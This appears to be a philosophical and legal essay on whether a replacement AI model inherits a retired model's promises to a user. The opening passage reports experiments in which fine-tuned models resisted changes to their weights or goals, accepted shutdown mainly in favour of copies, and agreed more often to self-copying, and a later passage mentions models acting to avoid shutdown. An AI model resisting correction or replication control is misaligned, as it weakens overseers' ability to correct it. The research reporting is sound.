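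The models mostly resisted changes to whatever they had learned to identify with. The family versions, for instance, rejected changes to their weights, instance, goal and preferences 17 to 35 percentage points less often than the untrained models did. The family versions' 39 per cent in the third column is probably too low, because many of their answers described both deployments as parts of one self, and the researchers counted these as a "no". Many models accepted replacement if what they identified with survived. The preference versions approved being shut down in favour of an exact copy 84 per cent of the time, but in favour of an unrelated model only 13 per cent.

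None of the scenarios involved a promise, so applying the results to Dana is an extrapolation. If model B identified with its model family, it would probably treat model A's offer of weekly reviews as its own. If it identified with its weights, it would regard A as someone else, even if B were only a lightly fine-tuned version of A. If it identified with its preferences, it might accept the promises of any model that shared them, including a rival company's. If it identified with a single instance, it could disown what it had told Dana in another window that morning. The researchers produced all these attitudes with 150 steps of training, so a company could probably train its model to have whichever one it preferred.

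Teaching models that they are one continuing family also carries a risk. When asked whether to make a second copy of themselves that would bring no practical benefit, untrained models agreed 15 per cent of the time and the family versions 42 per cent. The family versions also made the successor a continuation of themselves about half the time, as the table shows, while the untrained models almost always chose a successor that follows the operator. A company could get the reviews done more safely by training model B to honour its predecessor's commitments without teaching it that it is its predecessor.

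The figures are averages over five models, and the researchers trained each version only once. Every decision was a multiple-choice answer to an imagined situation, so the results show only what the models say they would choose. Some baselines also rest on few decisions. The untrained gpt-oss, for example, usually declined to answer and reached a decision about replacing its weights in only nine of 64 attempts.

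### What a lasting agreement would require

The philosopher Maria Sekatskaya has proposed an agreement between humans and advanced AI systems that is much larger than a promise to review chapters, and it depends on the AI party lasting. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) argues that people can't control highly capable systems by force indefinitely and should offer them a "Synthetic Social Contract" instead. The systems would gain a legal right not to be deleted and ownership of their weights and of the computing resources they need to exist. In return, they would pay taxes and be legally responsible for their conduct.

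Only a genuine agent could enter such a contract, and Sekatskaya lists five conditions for being one. Today's models already meet two of them to some extent, she thinks, since they act to preserve themselves and respond to reasons. They also need to start actions on their own initiative. The other two conditions are about lasting, and both bear on model B:

- **Psychological continuity over time.** The system needs an active memory that carries its beliefs, intentions and dispositions forward, so that its long-term plans hold together. Its core characteristics should change slowly, if at all.
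- **A stable personality frame.** This is her term for the basic reasoning capacities, preferences and higher-order goals that guide an agent's behaviour. The agent may change itself, but the changes have to fit this frame and come from within.

Under these conditions, neither a shared character nor a set of notes is enough alone, because a successor needs A's character for the frame and a record of Dana for the memory. Sekatskaya also thinks current models have strong continuity only within a single chat, so model A would hardly have qualified as a lasting party even before the company retired it.

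She requires that changes come from within, and she counts a substitution by developers without the system's consent as a kind of manipulation that undermines its free agency. On her account, even a model B that matched A in character and had all of A's memories would replace the agent that dealt with Dana rather than be a later stage of it. Korsgaard's objection to drastic changes imposed from outside supports a similar conclusion.

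This test of whether a promise survives seems too strict. If somebody hypnotises a man into promising to sell his house, the promise probably doesn't bind him. But if he promises freely and somebody hypnotises him a month later so that he no longer wants to sell, the buyer still has a claim. Manipulation invalidates a promise that it produces, but later interference is at most an excuse for not keeping one. If outside interference ended commitments, a company could free its models from every promise by adjusting them.

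Sekatskaya asks who could be a party to a contract, not who inherits one, and under her proposal the question of inheritance would mostly not arise. If deleting model A were a crime and A owned the computing resources it ran on, A would still be there to keep its promise to Dana to review chapter seven. Sekatskaya leaves the question of how to count agents that can be copied to public debate, and a court would need an answer before it could decide which copy owed the review.

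### Reading a record and remembering

Information about Dana's conversation with model A normally reaches model B only through model B's context. The product's software typically rebuilds this context for each reply, adding saved notes or passages from a search of her old chats to the current conversation. If the software leaves out the sentence about the co-author, that sentence doesn't affect the reply, even though it is still in storage.

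For people, reading a record is different from remembering. A woman remembers promising to look after a neighbour's cat because making the promise left a trace in her. If she reads about the promise in her sister's diary, she learns the same fact but remembers nothing, and she can tell the difference. Model B may not be able to tell. If the company moves the whole conversation over, the words "I will never show your drafts to your co-author" appear where B's own earlier words would, with nothing to mark them as another model's. B is like a man with amnesia who finds a diary in handwriting that could be his or his twin's.

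The difference is also smaller for models than for people, because model A relied on text too. In week five it knew what it had promised in week one because it could read the transcript. If reading a transcript never counts as remembering, then model A never remembered its own promise. If reading was enough for model A, there must be a reason why it isn't enough for model B. One possible reason is that A was rereading words its own weights had produced, and would have understood them much as it did when it wrote them. B is a new reader, and may take "review" to mean a paragraph of encouragement when A meant three pages of criticism.

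Records are also easier to tamper with than human memories, because anyone who can add text to model B's context can add a promise. If the co-author can edit the project's shared notes, he can insert a false record that the previous assistant agreed to send him every chapter, and B has no memory to check it against. So a note is only evidence that somebody made a promise, and its strength depends on who could have written it. A list of commitments that users can't alter would be more reliable than a summary.

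### The doctor who takes over the notes

Jonathan Birch thinks that the lasting character in a chatbot conversation is an illusion, and he supports this with a medical example. Patients in Britain used to see the same family doctor at each visit, but now they often see a different one. Birch imagines a doctor who offers to fix this by writing a detailed transcript of every appointment for his successor to read, claiming that this will make the successor the same doctor. No patient would accept that claim. Birch thinks the steps of a chatbot conversation are in the same position, because only a text connects them.

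Keeling and Street, whose reply first appeared in January 2026, agree about the doctors but not about the chatbots. The second doctor is a different person from the first, with a different temperament and different memories, even after reading the notes. But if the second doctor were a functional duplicate of the first, with identical memories and dispositions, it would be reasonable to call the two psychologically continuous. Two running copies of one model are duplicates in this sense.

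This helps while model A is handling the conversation on several machines, but it doesn't cover a change of model. Keeling and Street accept that Birch could fall back on such cases, so they add a more ambitious argument. They claim that the character a user talks to emerges between the user and whatever model is responding, as each works out what the other believes and wants, and isn't inside any model. The conversation records the result. They hold that something really has a mind if we can't predict its behaviour efficiently without supposing that it does. A volleyball with a painted face fails this test because it does nothing unless somebody throws it. A chatbot character passes because it answers back, and two strangers could make the same predictions about it and check them.

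On this view, a character can continue when the model underneath it changes. Keeling and Street compare this to the Dread Pirate Roberts in William Goldman's novel *The Princess Bride*, a name that a series of men take over. They think continuity fails only when the new model can't represent the character's psychology and write in keeping with it. If the company moved Dana's old conversation to model B, and B continued in the same character, the character that offered her weekly reviews would still be there.

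They don't discuss promises, but another of their examples can be extended to cover promises. Callum and Roberta are playing *Dungeons & Dragons*, with Callum as a bard called Cadenza. Suppose that Cadenza promises Roberta's character, a queen, to sing at her banquet, and that Callum himself promises Roberta to bring the crisps next week. Then Callum moves away and a friend takes over his character. The other players will still expect Cadenza to sing at the banquet, but they won't expect the friend to bring the crisps.

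Model A's offer to Dana was more like the crisps than the song in one respect, because reviewing chapters is real work. But Callum made his promise about the crisps as the person behind the character, and Keeling and Street doubt that a chatbot has anyone behind its character. If they are right, the character is the only candidate for the promisor within the conversation, so a model that takes over the character takes over its real promises too. This may be the best argument that model B is bound by something other than its own words.

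The argument depends on several things that Dana can't count on. Keeling and Street claim to have shown only that chatbot characters plausibly have minds if their theory of minds is true. Their characters exist only in actual conversations, so if Dana opens a new chat with model B and the software supplies a note about her reviews, she is probably talking to a new character that has read about the old one. They also say that a sudden change may end a character, as when a user tricks a model into behaving completely differently. They compare this to brain damage that alters someone's personality. A switch from A to a very different B might have the same effect, though a slow drift over a long conversation wouldn't.

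Keeling and Street's other fictional case depends on an agreement that models A and B never made. In the film *The Prestige*, twin brothers live as one man, the magician Alfred Borden. If one twin, as Borden, promises a stagehand a rise, the other ought to pay it, though ordinary twins would have no such duty. The brothers' likeness lets them live as one man, but the second twin owes the money because they agreed to share a life, including its obligations.

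Suppose the old doctor in Birch's example promised to phone a patient with her test results on Friday and wrote this in the notes. His successor reads them on Thursday. Most people would expect her to phone, even though she is a different doctor. If the notes also recorded his promise to come to the patient's wedding, his successor wouldn't have to go. Both promises are in the notes, so the notes can't explain the difference. She learns from them only what the patient expects, and her reason to phone is that she has taken over the patient's care.

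### Four versions of model B

Suppose the company trained model B from scratch, Dana starts a new conversation with it, and her drafts are still in the project folder. The company may or may not have given B the same character as A, and the software may or may not supply B with notes of both promises.

| | With model A's notes | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| **Same character** | B knows about both promises and is inclined to do what A said it would | B would probably agree to both if Dana asked, but doesn't know about them |
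| **Different character** | B knows about both promises but may not care about them | B neither knows about the promises nor has A's inclinations |

Dana will hardly notice the change, because Model B has its predecessor's character and notes. It asks for chapter seven on Monday and refuses the co-author's request. Once it tells Dana that the reviews will continue, it has made a promise of its own.

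If model B has model A's character but not its notes, it is as kind and careful as A was. When the co-author asks for chapter five, B sends the file because co-authors usually see each other's drafts. Model A would have done the same if Dana had never mentioned the subject.

A model B that has the notes but a different character may be more eager to please whoever is asking. It reads that its predecessor promised secrecy, decides that the promise doesn't concern it, and sends the chapter with a friendly message. Dana would be angrier about this than about the mistake made in ignorance, but her anger doesn't prove that B was bound. She could reasonably be just as angry with a human assistant who had promised nothing but shared the drafts knowing she wanted them kept private.

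If model B has neither the notes nor the character of its predecessor, it is no more bound by the promise to Dana than a stranger would be. Someone else may still owe Dana something.

For a newly trained model, the notes are the only real connection to model A. They exist only because of what A said to Dana, whereas a similar character is like the resemblance between twins and doesn't connect the new model to A. Parfit's rule that character is more relevant than memory would therefore wrongly rank the two mixed versions, placing the well-meaning model without notes closer to being bound. But the notes are a weak connection. The co-author would have the same connection to A if he found and read them, and nobody would say that he then owed Dana four reviews.

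### Bound without knowing it

The notes also affect whether a successor can be blamed for breaking a promise, which is easy to confuse with whether it is bound by one. If a man promises to meet a friend for lunch, is concussed the day before, and forgets, he was still obliged to be there, but nobody should blame him. If he overhears a stranger promising to meet the friend, he knows about the lunch but has no obligation to go. So whether someone is bound by a promise doesn't depend on whether they know about it.

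The two possibilities call for different responses from model B when Dana pastes the old transcript into the chat and asks what happened to her review of chapter seven. If model B is bound, it was in the concussed man's position until then, and it should apologise, review the chapter late and keep to the schedule from now on. If it is not bound, it owes her no apology for missing the review. It may offer to take over the reviews or decline to, but any offer would be new rather than part of the old promise.

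If model B *is* bound, whether the missing notes excuse it depends on why they were missing. If B could have searched Dana's old chats and didn't bother, it is like someone who keeps a calendar and never checks it. If Dana deleted the old conversation herself, she can remind B of the promises but can hardly complain that it forgot them. B may also have received a summary of the notes that mentioned the book but left out the co-author, in which case it couldn't have known from the summary that anything was missing.

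Even so, B can often guess that something is missing. It finds six chapters with detailed comments in a folder for a ten-chapter book, so it has evidently joined partway through an arrangement. It could ask Dana whether she had agreed a schedule with the previous assistant, and whether anyone shouldn't see the drafts. Asking takes one line, and B should do it before sending a draft to anybody, because it can't get the draft back. This is ordinary care with other people's work, so B owes it to Dana whether or not model A's promises bind it.

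If B asks and Dana doesn't think to mention the co-author, B has about as good an excuse as it could have, but that excuse covers only B. The company decided what to pass on when it replaced model A, so if it left out the promises, it is responsible for B's ignorance.

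## Whether the developer's intentions carry a promise

The company did more than choose which notes to pass on. It decided that model B should take over Dana's account, and someone who wants B to keep A's word might appeal to what the company meant by that. The appeal could rest on any of these claims:

- The company itself made the promise, and model A only spoke for it.
- The company means A and B to be one continuing assistant, so B made the promise too.
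- The company has trained or instructed B to do what A promised.

If the company made the promise, it owes Dana the reviews. If the company can make A and B one assistant, B owes them. If the company only instructs B to do the reviews, they may get done without anyone owing them to her.

### The company as promisor

In law, an agent deals with other people on behalf of a principal. If a letting agent tells a tenant that the landlord will replace the boiler by October, the landlord must replace it, provided the agent had authority to make that promise. The landlord may have given him that authority directly, or by putting him in a job that normally includes making such promises. He may instead have led the tenant to believe that the agent had authority. Lawyers call this apparent authority, and it binds the landlord even if he had privately told the agent not to make the promise. A landlord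 can also become bound by accepting the bargain when he hears of it.

The agent is not normally a party to the bargain. If he leaves in September, his replacement doesn't owe the tenant a boiler, though the landlord will probably ask her to arrange one. Model B would be in the replacement's position. The company would owe Dana four reviews and would probably use B to provide them, but it could instead pay a human editor or keep model A running for her. The company's promise of secrecy would protect Dana better than a model's, because it would cover every model and employee with access to her project folder.

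It is less clear that model A had authority. Nobody at the company told it to offer ten weeks of reviews. But the company offers the public an assistant that takes on tasks and says so in the first person, and users learn from the product what to expect of it. The company can weaken that impression with a notice that the assistant can't make commitments on its behalf. Moving Dana's account to B probably wouldn't count as accepting the bargain afterwards, since that normally requires knowing about the bargain, and the company could have moved the account without anyone there reading her conversation.

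### What courts have decided

Few courts have ruled on what chatbots tell people, and the best-known ruling doesn't use the law of agency. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's web page ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to give Moffatt the reduced rate. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages.

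The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. A company has to take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate. Air Canada hadn't done so, and Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on the chatbot's answer. The tribunal did not find that the chatbot had made a promise or that the airline was bound by a contract. When Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, the tribunal replied that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website.

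This ground would give Dana a narrower claim than a promise would, because it covers only statements that were misleading when made and the losses from relying on them. If the company had already fixed model A's retirement date when the assistant offered ten weeks of reviews, the offer was arguably misleading from the start, and Dana might recover the cost of hiring a reader for the last four chapters. If the company only decided to retire A in week five, it may have taken reasonable care throughout, although a promisor would still have broken its word. In Moffatt's case, the damages were the same either way. He received the gap between the full and reduced fares, which is also what the airline would have paid if it had done as the chatbot said.

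The ruling is also weak authority. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list on the law of obligations, calls it a low-level decision that analyses the problem rather superficially. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms without producing them, so a company that did produce its terms might have won.

A German court has since reached a similar result on different grounds. A chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a company run by two doctors, wrongly described them as specialists in aesthetic medicine. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the doctors responsible under unfair competition law and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Both this chatbot and Air Canada's gave customers wrong information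 about the business, and neither case required a ruling on whether a chatbot can commit a company to doing something.

The Hangzhou Internet Court has decided a case about a promise made by an AI assistant. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), Mr Liang asked a general-purpose assistant about university admissions, and it invented a campus. When he objected, it insisted that the campus existed and said he would receive 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After he showed it the university's own information, it admitted the error and suggested that he sue. He sued for 9,999 yuan and lost in December 2025. Neither side appealed.

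Zhejiang Legal Daily's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report on the case in a legal newspaper, sets out why the "promise" didn't bind the company:

- An AI has no legal standing of its own, so it can't act as the company's agent, representative or messenger.
- The company had not used the model as a tool to form or convey an intention to pay.
- Common attitudes and business customs don't yet make it reasonable to rely on a promise that a model generates at random.
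- Nothing showed that the company had outwardly agreed to be bound by what the model wrote.

The first reason would rule out the letting-agent comparison altogether, at least in China. The others depend on facts that can change. A company could announce that it will honour its assistant's commitments, and customers may come to rely on them routinely. Dana's reliance was also more reasonable than Mr Liang's, because reviewing chapters is an ordinary use of such an assistant, while hardly anyone expects one to hand out 100,000 yuan.

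According to DLA Piper, a 2025 California statute, AB 316, stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". So a company couldn't put all the blame on a model it has since retired. This narrows the kind of responsibility gap that Löhr describes, but it only removes a defence. Dana would still have to show that the company owed her something, and the company could still dispute causation, foreseeability and how much she was at fault.

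### Whether the company can make two models one

If model B were the old assistant with improvements, it would be bound by the old assistant's promises because it would have made them itself. But the developer's saying so doesn't make it true, since developers can be wrong about whether two things they made are the same.

*A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* offers a test that doesn't depend on what the maker says. Each system has a function, such as predicting credit risk, and a trustworthiness profile, which is a list of standards it has to meet, such as staying above 90 per cent accuracy. A score τ measures how well it meets them. A system *x* at time *t*₁ is the same system at a later time *t*₂ if and only if:

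1. it has the same function at both times;
2. it has the same trustworthiness profile at both times;
3. τ(*t*₁) = τ(*t*₂).

In the paper's toy example, τ is 1 when accuracy is at least 90 per cent, 0.5 when it is between 70 and 90, and 0 below that. Suppose the only standard for Dana's assistant is the share of a chapter's continuity errors it catches. Model A catches 94 per cent and model B catches 91. Both score 1, so the assistant persists even though the company has replaced A with B. If B caught 89 per cent, τ would fall to 0.5 and Dana would have a different assistant.

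One of the paper's cases tests how much the developer's word counts. A company adapts its conversational assistant for a second country by fine-tuning the model, moderating its content and adding a new user safety standard. The chief executive and the lawyers call the result "just another version" of the original, while the engineers think there are now two systems. The paper's account favours the engineers, because the two have different profiles. But the company writes the profile, so it could cancel every promise by adding one safety standard when it switched models.

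The account also counts too many things as the same. It implies that two warehouse sorting machines running different models are identical as sorting robots if they meet the same standards equally well. But they are still two machines, just as Parfit's two white billiard balls are two balls.

In another case, a bug lowers the quality of a fitness app. The company replaces the app's model, and the app recovers its old score. The paper concludes that the original app did not persist. Yet the app has the same function, profile and score before the bug and after the repair, so the three conditions, read literally, make it the same app. The conclusion follows only if the app must also keep up its standards in between, and the paper does describe a continuous path from one time to the other. On that reading, a system that becomes untrustworthy stops existing, so an assistant that began leaking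 drafts would no longer be the one that had promised to keep them private. The test suits a hospital asking whether its diagnostic system is still the one it had a month ago, but it suits promises badly, because it releases the promisor as soon as it becomes untrustworthy.

The company's intention still matters as evidence of what it led Dana to believe. Newspapers have run advice columns for decades under one pen name while the writers changed. If one writer promises to answer every letter, the next writer didn't make that promise, but the newspaper wanted readers to think of a single columnist, so it can't dismiss the promise because the first writer has left. Similarly, a company that told users their assistant had merely improved would be encouraging Dana to treat the old offer as still open, and her complaint would be against the company rather than B.

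### Tracing an AI to an owner, or to itself

In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib distinguish two ways the law might need to identify AI systems. Thin identification ties each AI action to a human or company that can answer for it. Thick identification sorts AIs into separate, lasting agents with stable goals, so that the law can reward or penalise the agents themselves. They think the law will need both, because people who use AI agents can't watch every decision.

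Retiring model A barely affects thin identification. The same company ran model A and runs model B, so Dana knows whom to complain to. Thick identification is much harder after a replacement. Arbel and colleagues imagine an agent that starts as one version of Claude and then receives new weights, a new system prompt and new conversations. They don't think psychological continuity shows how much of this change the agent can survive.

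Another argument concerns goals and uses the example of twins called Anna and Betty. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty does won't deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, the law has to treat them as one agent. Likewise, a model A that cared what happened to its successor, B, might promise more carefully if B would be penalised for A's broken promises. This is a reason for penalising B, but it doesn't show that B made the promises, since people who share every goal can still have separate debts.

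The twins example does suggest a complaint about how companies replace models. Arbel and colleagues point out that Anna could give all her property to Betty so that nobody could seize it to compensate Anna's victims. A company does something similar if it moves A's users, files and reputation to B but treats A's promises as no longer binding.

Their solution is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An AI would act for it by presenting a digital certificate, and could give other AIs limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. If model A had used the certificate when it promised Dana her reviews, the A-corp would owe them, even after model B took over the certificate. The A-corp could also bar model A from promising work beyond its retirement date.

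For now this is a proposal, and it could leave promisees with little protection. The owners could normally lose only what they had invested, so an A-corp with little money could make large promises and then fail. Courts could sometimes hold the owners personally liable, for example if they had given the company too little capital.

### Offices, companies, states and heirs

People already have different ways to keep an obligation in force after the person who took it on is gone. Only some of these have a counterpart for AI models.

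| What changes | Who is bound afterwards | What carries the obligation | Nearest counterpart for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new official takes office | The new official, while in office | The rules of the office | The role of Dana's assistant, if the company set rules for it |
| A company gets new directors | The company | Its legal existence and its property | The company that runs both models |
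| A state gets a new government | The state | International law, which treats it as the same party | The same company under new management |
| An heir inherits from a debtor | The estate, and in some countries the heir | The dead person's property | Dana's drafts and account, though model A owned neither |

The claim that the company was the promisor fits the way promises bind companies and states. A firm stays bound after its whole staff has changed, and a state stays bound under a new government, even one that rejects its predecessor. In 1923 William Howard Taft, arbitrating between Britain and Costa Rica, held that the short-lived Tinoco government had been able to bind the country, although its successor had passed a law annulling many of its acts. But neither the new staff nor the members of the new government personally owe the debt. A new director deals with the company's debts only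 because she now helps to run the company.

Succession in office is closer to what Dana wants from model B, because the new holder has to act personally. If somebody sues an American federal official over official business and the official leaves, the successor automatically becomes the defendant. But the rules of an office usually determine in advance which commitments belong to it, and whoever takes the job agrees to those rules. Nobody has written such rules for model B's job, and B didn't agree to take it. A company could write them, for instance by deciding that a schedule of work belongs to the role and a remark about tone does not, but it would be harder to get B's agreement.

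A comparison with inheritance suggests different answers for the two promises made to Dana. In England and the United States, creditors generally collect from the estate before the heirs receive anything, and the heirs don't owe the rest. French heirs who accept an estate outright can owe more than it contains. A contract that depended on the dead person's own skill, such as a contract to paint a portrait, usually ends. The promise of weekly reviews is rather like that contract, since Dana accepted it from an assistant whose judgement she knew. The promise of secrecy is more closely tied to the drafts, which model B has received. English law also protects confidential information from people who never promised anything, if they receive it knowing that somebody gave it in confidence. A court would apply that rule to the company rather than to B, but the moral reason behind it extends to any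 recipient that can have duties. B's knowledge of the old promise also matters more here than it would for an ordinary debt, because a recipient who doesn't know that a draft is confidential does nothing wrong by sharing it.

### Instructing the new model

When a shop changes hands, the new owner may tell the staff to accept vouchers that the old owner issued. The staff then owe it to their employer to accept them, but customers have a claim only if the new owner has taken on the old shop's debts or told them that the vouchers are still good. Otherwise the owner can change the instruction without wronging anyone.

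If the company trains model B to keep model A's promises, B may well review chapter seven, but Dana would still be in the same position as the customer. B would be following the company's instruction, and if the company withdrew that instruction, she would have no claim unless the company had told her about it.

The Model Spec is OpenAI's main public statement of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec ranks instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build products on its models, and from users, so that a model can tell which should prevail. A retired model's promise isn't an instruction from any of them. If Dana had asked for secrecy and B could see the request, B would have a user's instruction to follow. If model A had volunteered secrecy and she had only accepted, B would have a weaker basis for keeping the secret.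 The Spec's guidance on side effects would help her more, because it has models weigh whether an action is irreversible, as sending a draft is.

OpenAI says that the Spec describes "the model, not the entire product", and that memory is one of the product's other layers. So even if the Spec had a rule about predecessors' commitments, the software would still have to pass those commitments on. The Spec also changes often, and usually describes behaviour no more than about three months ahead. That is just long enough to cover ten weeks of reviews, but not a promise of secrecy with no end date.

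The Spec also contains promises that OpenAI makes itself. For example, OpenAI promises that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will never use system messages to intentionally compromise a model's objectivity. This promise binds the company whichever model is running, so retiring a model doesn't end it.

Anthropic's approach relies more on the model's own values. Its constitution for Claude dates from January 2026. Arbel and colleagues describe the company as trying to give Claude its own goals of being helpful, honest and harmless, which hold even when users or Anthropic's employees ask for something else. Honesty alone wouldn't oblige model B to review chapter seven, because declining to do what another model offered isn't lying. But it would be a reason to tell Dana that the model that made the offer is no longer there.

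Anthropic's commitment to keep its older models' weights is partly a response to models that have acted to avoid shutdown. Arbel and colleagues point out that such a commitment can persuade a model to accept shutdown only if what the company preserves shares the model's goals. If those goals belong to one conversation or a group of cooperating instances, keeping the weights may not be enough. So the company can know exactly what it promised and still be unsure whether it kept the promise to the intended party.

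## Quasi-promises: holding a commitment one did not make

Suppose the company promised Dana nothing and model B hasn't yet spoken to her. Model B can then owe her the reviews as promised only if it holds a commitment that model A made. This is hard to say in ordinary language, because "my promise" normally means a promise I made. Philosophers faced a similar problem with memory and avoided it by defining a wider concept.

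### Remembering somebody else's past

If a man seems to remember a battle but wasn't there, he doesn't remember it. Joseph Butler saw a difficulty here for Locke. If remembering an act already implies having done it, memory can't explain what makes someone the person who did it.

Shoemaker (1970), in *Persons and Their Pasts*, described a state he called quasi-remembering. Someone who claims to remember an event implies that he was aware of it when it happened. Someone who claims to quasi-remember it implies only that somebody was. Parfit, in *Personal Identity* (1971), sketched a definition along the same lines. A person quasi-remembers an experience if:

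1. she has a belief about a past experience that seems to her like a memory;
2. someone did have such an experience;
3. her belief depends on that experience in the same way, whatever that is, as a memory depends on the experience remembered.

Ordinary memories meet all three conditions, so they are quasi-memories of one's own past. Parfit imagines asking one of the two people who result from a division whether he has heard a certain piece of music before. He might be sure that he quasi-remembers hearing it, but unsure whether he or the original person heard it. A quasi-memory of doing something shows only that somebody did it, not who did it (Roache 2006).

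When model B reads "I will never show your drafts to your co-author" in the old conversation, it faces the further question of whether it made that promise. Shoemaker points out that a man who accurately remembers shouting that Johnson should be impeached can't be wrong about who shouted. A quasi-memory doesn't guarantee this. Parfit thinks that people who had other people's quasi-memories would learn to say "Someone—probably I—did that". Shoemaker says they could presume the act was their own until they had evidence to the contrary. For model B, a notice that the company has retired model A is such evidence.

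Parfit's third condition, the causal one, matters a great deal. Shoemaker tries leaving it out. A quasi-memory of an explosion in New York would then only have to match an experience somebody had at some time, so the explosion could have been in an identical city in a remote galaxy. With a causal link, one could in principle trace the belief back to a particular explosion. But not every causal link is enough. Suppose a man tells a friend about an event, forgets it completely, and later hears about it from the friend. His knowledge comes indirectly from his own experience, but he doesn't remember the event.

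Some philosophers reject the idea of quasi-memory. Daniel Morgan thinks it is a mistake to suppose that anyone could have a memory-like relation to another person's past. John McDowell has argued that the newer accounts of personal identity face the same kind of objection as Locke's, though *Memory, Quasi-Memory, and Pseudo-Quasi-Memory* (2009) criticises his argument. If the doubters are right, quasi-memory is a poor model for quasi-promises. But an obligation doesn't have to feel like anything to the person who has it, and people already take over one another's debts, so these doubts may not extend to promises.

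### From quasi-intention to quasi-promise

Parfit treats intentions in the same way. He allows that it may be a logical truth that people can intend to perform only their own actions, and then introduces quasi-intentions, with which one person could intend to perform another's. A man who is about to divide might quasi-intend, as one of the resulting people, to continue his present career, and as the other, to try something new. Parfit says "as one of them" because merely intending that someone else should do something won't get that person to do it, whereas the man who divides needs only to form the intention, which the resulting people inherit. He does have to be able to tell them apart in advance, and either of them may abandon the intention he inherited.

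Parfit then adds that someone who can quasi-intend could also "make q-promises, and be q-responsible for". He doesn't define a q-promise, and there seems to be no developed account of one elsewhere. His phrase is also about the maker, who promises "as" a later person, whereas Dana needs to know about the later party. The definition below copies the pattern of quasi-memory, but neither Parfit nor Shoemaker gives it. Let *M* be the maker of a promise, *D* the promisee and *H* a possible holder. *H* holds a quasi-promise to *D* to do X if:

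1. *M* promised *D* to do X;
2. *H* stands in the right relation to *M*;
3. *H* is bound to *D* to do X because of the promise and that relation, whether or not *H* has done anything else to bind itself.

An ordinary promise is the special case in which *H* and *M* are the same. The four-item list that Wei and colleagues use for commitments would need a fifth item, so that it records the maker separately from the party that now owes the action:

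⟨model B, model A, Dana, the week for chapter 7 has come, review chapter 7⟩

Like the causal condition on quasi-memory, the second condition rules out absurd results, such as a rival company's model holding model A's promise. The definition doesn't specify the right relation, just as Parfit didn't specify how a memory depends on an experience. It also doesn't show that anyone ever holds a promise they didn't make.

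The division case gives some reason to think that someone could hold a commitment they did not make. Suppose a man promises his sister on Monday to help her move house on Saturday, and he divides on Tuesday. If Parfit is right that neither resulting person is him, neither promised her anything. Yet both quasi-remember promising, and both have inherited the plan to help. She would be surprised to hear on Saturday that neither was obliged to come. If they ought to help even before they have spoken to her, they hold a quasi-promise.

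Guilt is a different matter, even though Parfit puts quasi-responsibility in the same list. *Does Division Multiply Desert?* asks, as Parfit did, whether Lefty and Righty deserve punishment. Whatever the answer, someone can be bound by another person's promise without being guilty of what that person did. Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, agrees with Joel Feinberg that "there can be no such thing as vicarious guilt". If model A had told the co-author the plot of chapter three, model B could be bound to secrecy from then on without being to blame for the leak.

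### Whether the power to promise reaches that far

The analogy has a weak point. Quasi-memory redescribes a mental state. Take away the requirement that the experience was one's own, and the belief is still there, along with its cause. Promising, though, is the use of a power to create an obligation, and the power seems to reach only the one who uses it. The objection goes like this:

1. A promise obliges someone only if its maker had authority over that party's conduct.
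2. Model A had no authority over model B's conduct.
3. So model A's promise doesn't oblige model B, however closely the two are related.

Quasi-memory faces no similar obstacle, since one person's experience can cause another person's belief without anybody's authority. The objector can add that the definition of a quasi-promise assumes what has to be proved. One could define a quasi-spouse as someone who is married, because of some suitable relation, to a person whom somebody else married, but the definition wouldn't give anybody a spouse.

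Recent work on intention could widen what a promise can be about, but it does not get round this problem. Many philosophers hold that people can intend only their own actions. Ferrero (2013), in *Can I Only Intend My Own Actions?*, argues that a person's goal can include what other people do and that she can achieve it through them, as long as the effort starts with her. Model A could similarly promise that somebody will review Dana's chapters. But if no review appears, model A is still the one that has failed to keep its word.

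Parfit's quasi-intentions directly control another person's actions, and model A may have a little of that control over model B. If model B treats its predecessor's notes as its own to-do list, model A can write "review chapter seven on Monday" and model B will probably review it. But the co-author would have the same control if he could edit the notes, and nobody thinks he could create an obligation to Dana by adding an entry.

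A better reply starts from what Dana accepted. Suppose a hotel receptionist tells a guest that the night porter will wake her at five. The guest has accepted an assurance about whoever is on duty. The porter who starts work at ten ought to wake her, although he promised nothing. The receptionist was adding a task to the night porter's job, so she needed no authority over him personally, and he took on that task by doing the job. If Dana accepted model A's offer as an assurance about whoever is her assistant, model B could be bound by it in the same way. The first premise would then be too strict, since a promise could also oblige whoever fills a role, if the maker had authority to commit that role.

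Dana's acceptance can settle what counts as keeping the promise, so that a review by model B is as good as one by model A and she can't insist on the original reviewer. But she and model A can't give model B a duty just by agreeing between themselves, just as two hotel guests can't add a task to the night porter's shift. The porter has to make wake-up calls because the hotel lets receptionists book them and because he took the job. So this reply works only if the company lets model A make commitments for the role, and if the role binds a model that never applied for it. The promise is also easier to understand as a commitment of the role if model A says "Your assistant will review a chapter a week" rather than "I will".

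One of Parfit's resulting people could also inherit a resolution along with everything else, and perhaps a lightly fine-tuned model B could too. But in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, the obligation to the promisee also depends on having expressed the resolution, and model A expressed it. We therefore still have to ask whether A's act counts as B's.

### What would be left over

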